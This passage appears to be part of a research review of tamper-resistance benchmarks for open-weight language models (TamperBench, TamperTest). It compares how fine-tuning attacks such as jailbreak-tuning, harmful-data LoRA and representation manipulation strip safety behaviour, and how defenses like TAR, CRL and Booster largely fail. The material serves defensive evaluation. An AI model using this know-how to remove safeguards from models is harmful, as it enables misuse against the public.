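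Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model, or 360 trials per model, and used a search program called Optuna to choose the training settings for each trial. They kept the most harmful result for which accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen by no more than a tenth. This imitates an attacker who tries many settings and keeps the best.

### Results from TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defense built in. Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with the same 0-to-1 StrongREJECT score that Zloczower and colleagues used.

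For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90 under the worst attack. One version of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 models and averaged 0.84, but ordinary training on harmful data averaged almost as high, at 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA.

Picking the highest of 40 scores slightly overstates how harmful the model would look in a fresh test. The limit on lost ability is also imprecise, because a tenth of 45% accuracy is 4.5 points and the standard error with 560 test questions is about 2 points. Neither problem could explain scores this high in every model.

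Two of the five released defenses, CRL and TAR, did slightly better than the others. CRL trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. It lowered Llama's average score after the attacks with harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average across the harmful attacks was 0.85 with or without it. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack from about 45% to about 18%. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

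The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the original papers' default settings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness scores after harmful attacks with RSN-Tune (the safety-neuron method), Booster, CRL and SDD were all within 0.04 of the scores without a defense. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9%, which is about the level of guessing, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

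Hossain and colleagues called the Triplet method a leading defense in the abstract they released in February 2026, but they conclude in the version for an August conference that current defenses largely fail.

Preliminary runs on larger models gave similar results. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, each higher than its 8B counterpart.

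Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that Booster, T-Vaccine, TAR and RSN-Tune were designed for weaker attacks, so they ran a milder LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defenses against it. With tuning, Booster lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full attack, every tuned and untuned version scored at least 0.82.

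Users can also remove safeguards from a downloaded model without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, so resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test. In TamperBench, the attack on internal representations did comparatively little damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it is only one attack of this kind.

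### Scoring the whole run with TamperTest

TamperBench scores the model an attacker ends up with. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also count how long the protection lasts. They test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine two scores at each step t:

TRS(t) = safety(t) · capability(t)

Safety is the error rate on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this curve:

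TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values are all below 1, which implies that Dahlgren and Muhamed divided the area by the length of the run, T. Suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6 over a 500-step run and safety scores that fall from 0.7 to 0.3. If the first model's safety score stays at 0.7 until step 400 and then falls to 0.3 by step 500, its average safety is 0.66 and its TRI is 0.40. If the second model's score falls to 0.3 by step 100 and stays there, its average safety is 0.34 and its TRI is 0.20. A test at the end of the run would find no difference between them.

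Dahlgren and Muhamed compared 11 models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with built-in defenses. The version with LAT, which trains the model while disturbing its hidden states, scored 0.321. A version with representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's representations of hazardous knowledge, scored 0.297. The undefended comparison model, which was Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3, scored 0.316. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the 0.005 gap between LAT and no defense is too small to be meaningful.

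TAR came last, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety score was 0.917, which means the model answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its capability score of 0.144 fits this explanation, as do the formatting errors that Hossain and colleagues found.

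The TRI also depends on where a model starts. A model that never learned much biology gets a high safety score throughout, even if training doesn't change what it knows. Phi-3-Mini had the best score, 0.358, despite having no special defense against tampering. Measuring each model's loss of safety relative to its own starting point would come closer to measuring resistance. The integral measures recovered knowledge, so it can't show how long a model keeps refusing.

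A method that preserves safety for more training steps only delays a determined attacker, who can keep training past step 500, as in the longer runs by Zloczower and colleagues, and use whichever checkpoint works best. The full curve is more useful for judging the risk to honest users, who stop training once their task score is good enough.

### Users of open weights who want the protection

Many people who download a model don't want to make it harmful. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune Llama on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. Nobody can force the hospital to use protective methods such as freezing layers or adding safety examples, but it could choose to use them and has no reason to evade them.

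For an ordinary user, the most relevant tests use harmless data and realistic tasks. SPPFT's results on ordinary data are directly relevant. The failure of frozen layers after 100 harmful examples matters less, unless the user's own data might contain that many by accident. TamperBench's results for harmless data are also relevant, but these come from the worst of 40 recipes, and an ordinary user would probably do less damage. The milder attack, with 2% harmful data, is closer to what could happen by accident.

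The user also needs to be able to apply the method. The safety layers that SPPFT relies on have been published for four models, so anyone with a newer model has to repeat the search. AsFT and Safe LoRA require an unaligned version of the same model, which model developers don't always release. GuardSpace needs a few hundred harmful prompts, and mixing needs good safety examples, some of which the model can generate itself. Many users will find it easiest to combine mixing with a moderate learning rate, so a more complicated method should clearly outperform that combination on harmless data.

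Users can also test whichever method they choose on their own model and data, and they learn more from this than from a benchmark result for another model and dataset.

Some companies also fine-tune open models for their customers. Google Cloud offers full fine-tuning and LoRA for models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*), and Microsoft offers fine-tuning of Ministral-3B. These companies can make a defense the default by applying it to every training job they run, which would protect customers who had never heard of safety erosion. But they can't make it compulsory, because a customer who wants to avoid it can download the original weights and train them elsewhere.

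### Which tests match the claims

A test can be too easy or too hard to match a claim. The table compares the setting developers describe with the evidence for it.

| Defense and intended setting | Most relevant evidence | Does the evidence match the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| SPPFT, for users who want to keep a downloaded model safe | The developers' tests on harmless data | Yes, but no other group has repeated them |
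| SPPFT, for a provider whose customers may upload any data | Loss of refusal after 100 harmful examples with the layers still frozen | Yes, and it contradicts the claim |
| Antibody, for a provider that controls the training | Mathematics training with 20% harmful data | Yes, for harmful data mixed into an ordinary task |
| NeST, for a model that nobody will train again | Jailbreak prompts after fine-tuning for particular jobs and repair | Yes |
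| VaccineBooster, for a provider that controls only the starting model | Training on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data | Yes, but with only ten test prompts and one run |
| TAR, for open weights | TamperBench's search over attacks and settings | Yes, and the protection largely fails |

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* introduces VaccineBooster, which combines Vaccine and Booster. The paper's highest refusal rate after an attack was 50% (five of the ten prompts), using Booster alone.

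The researchers used open models to attack SPPFT's frozen layers, but the attack belongs to the hosted setting. They had the same control over training as a customer whose provider keeps those layers frozen but does not screen the training data.

RSN-Tune's failure in TamperBench is compatible with its developers' result, because they tested it on harmless mathematics data, not against deliberate attacks. Antibody's results can't support a claim about open weights, because the defender can't enforce half of the method when someone else runs the training. Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger training sets made the model less safe when the share of harmful examples was fixed at 20%, so even a provider that controls the training needs to test with as many harmful examples as its customers could upload.
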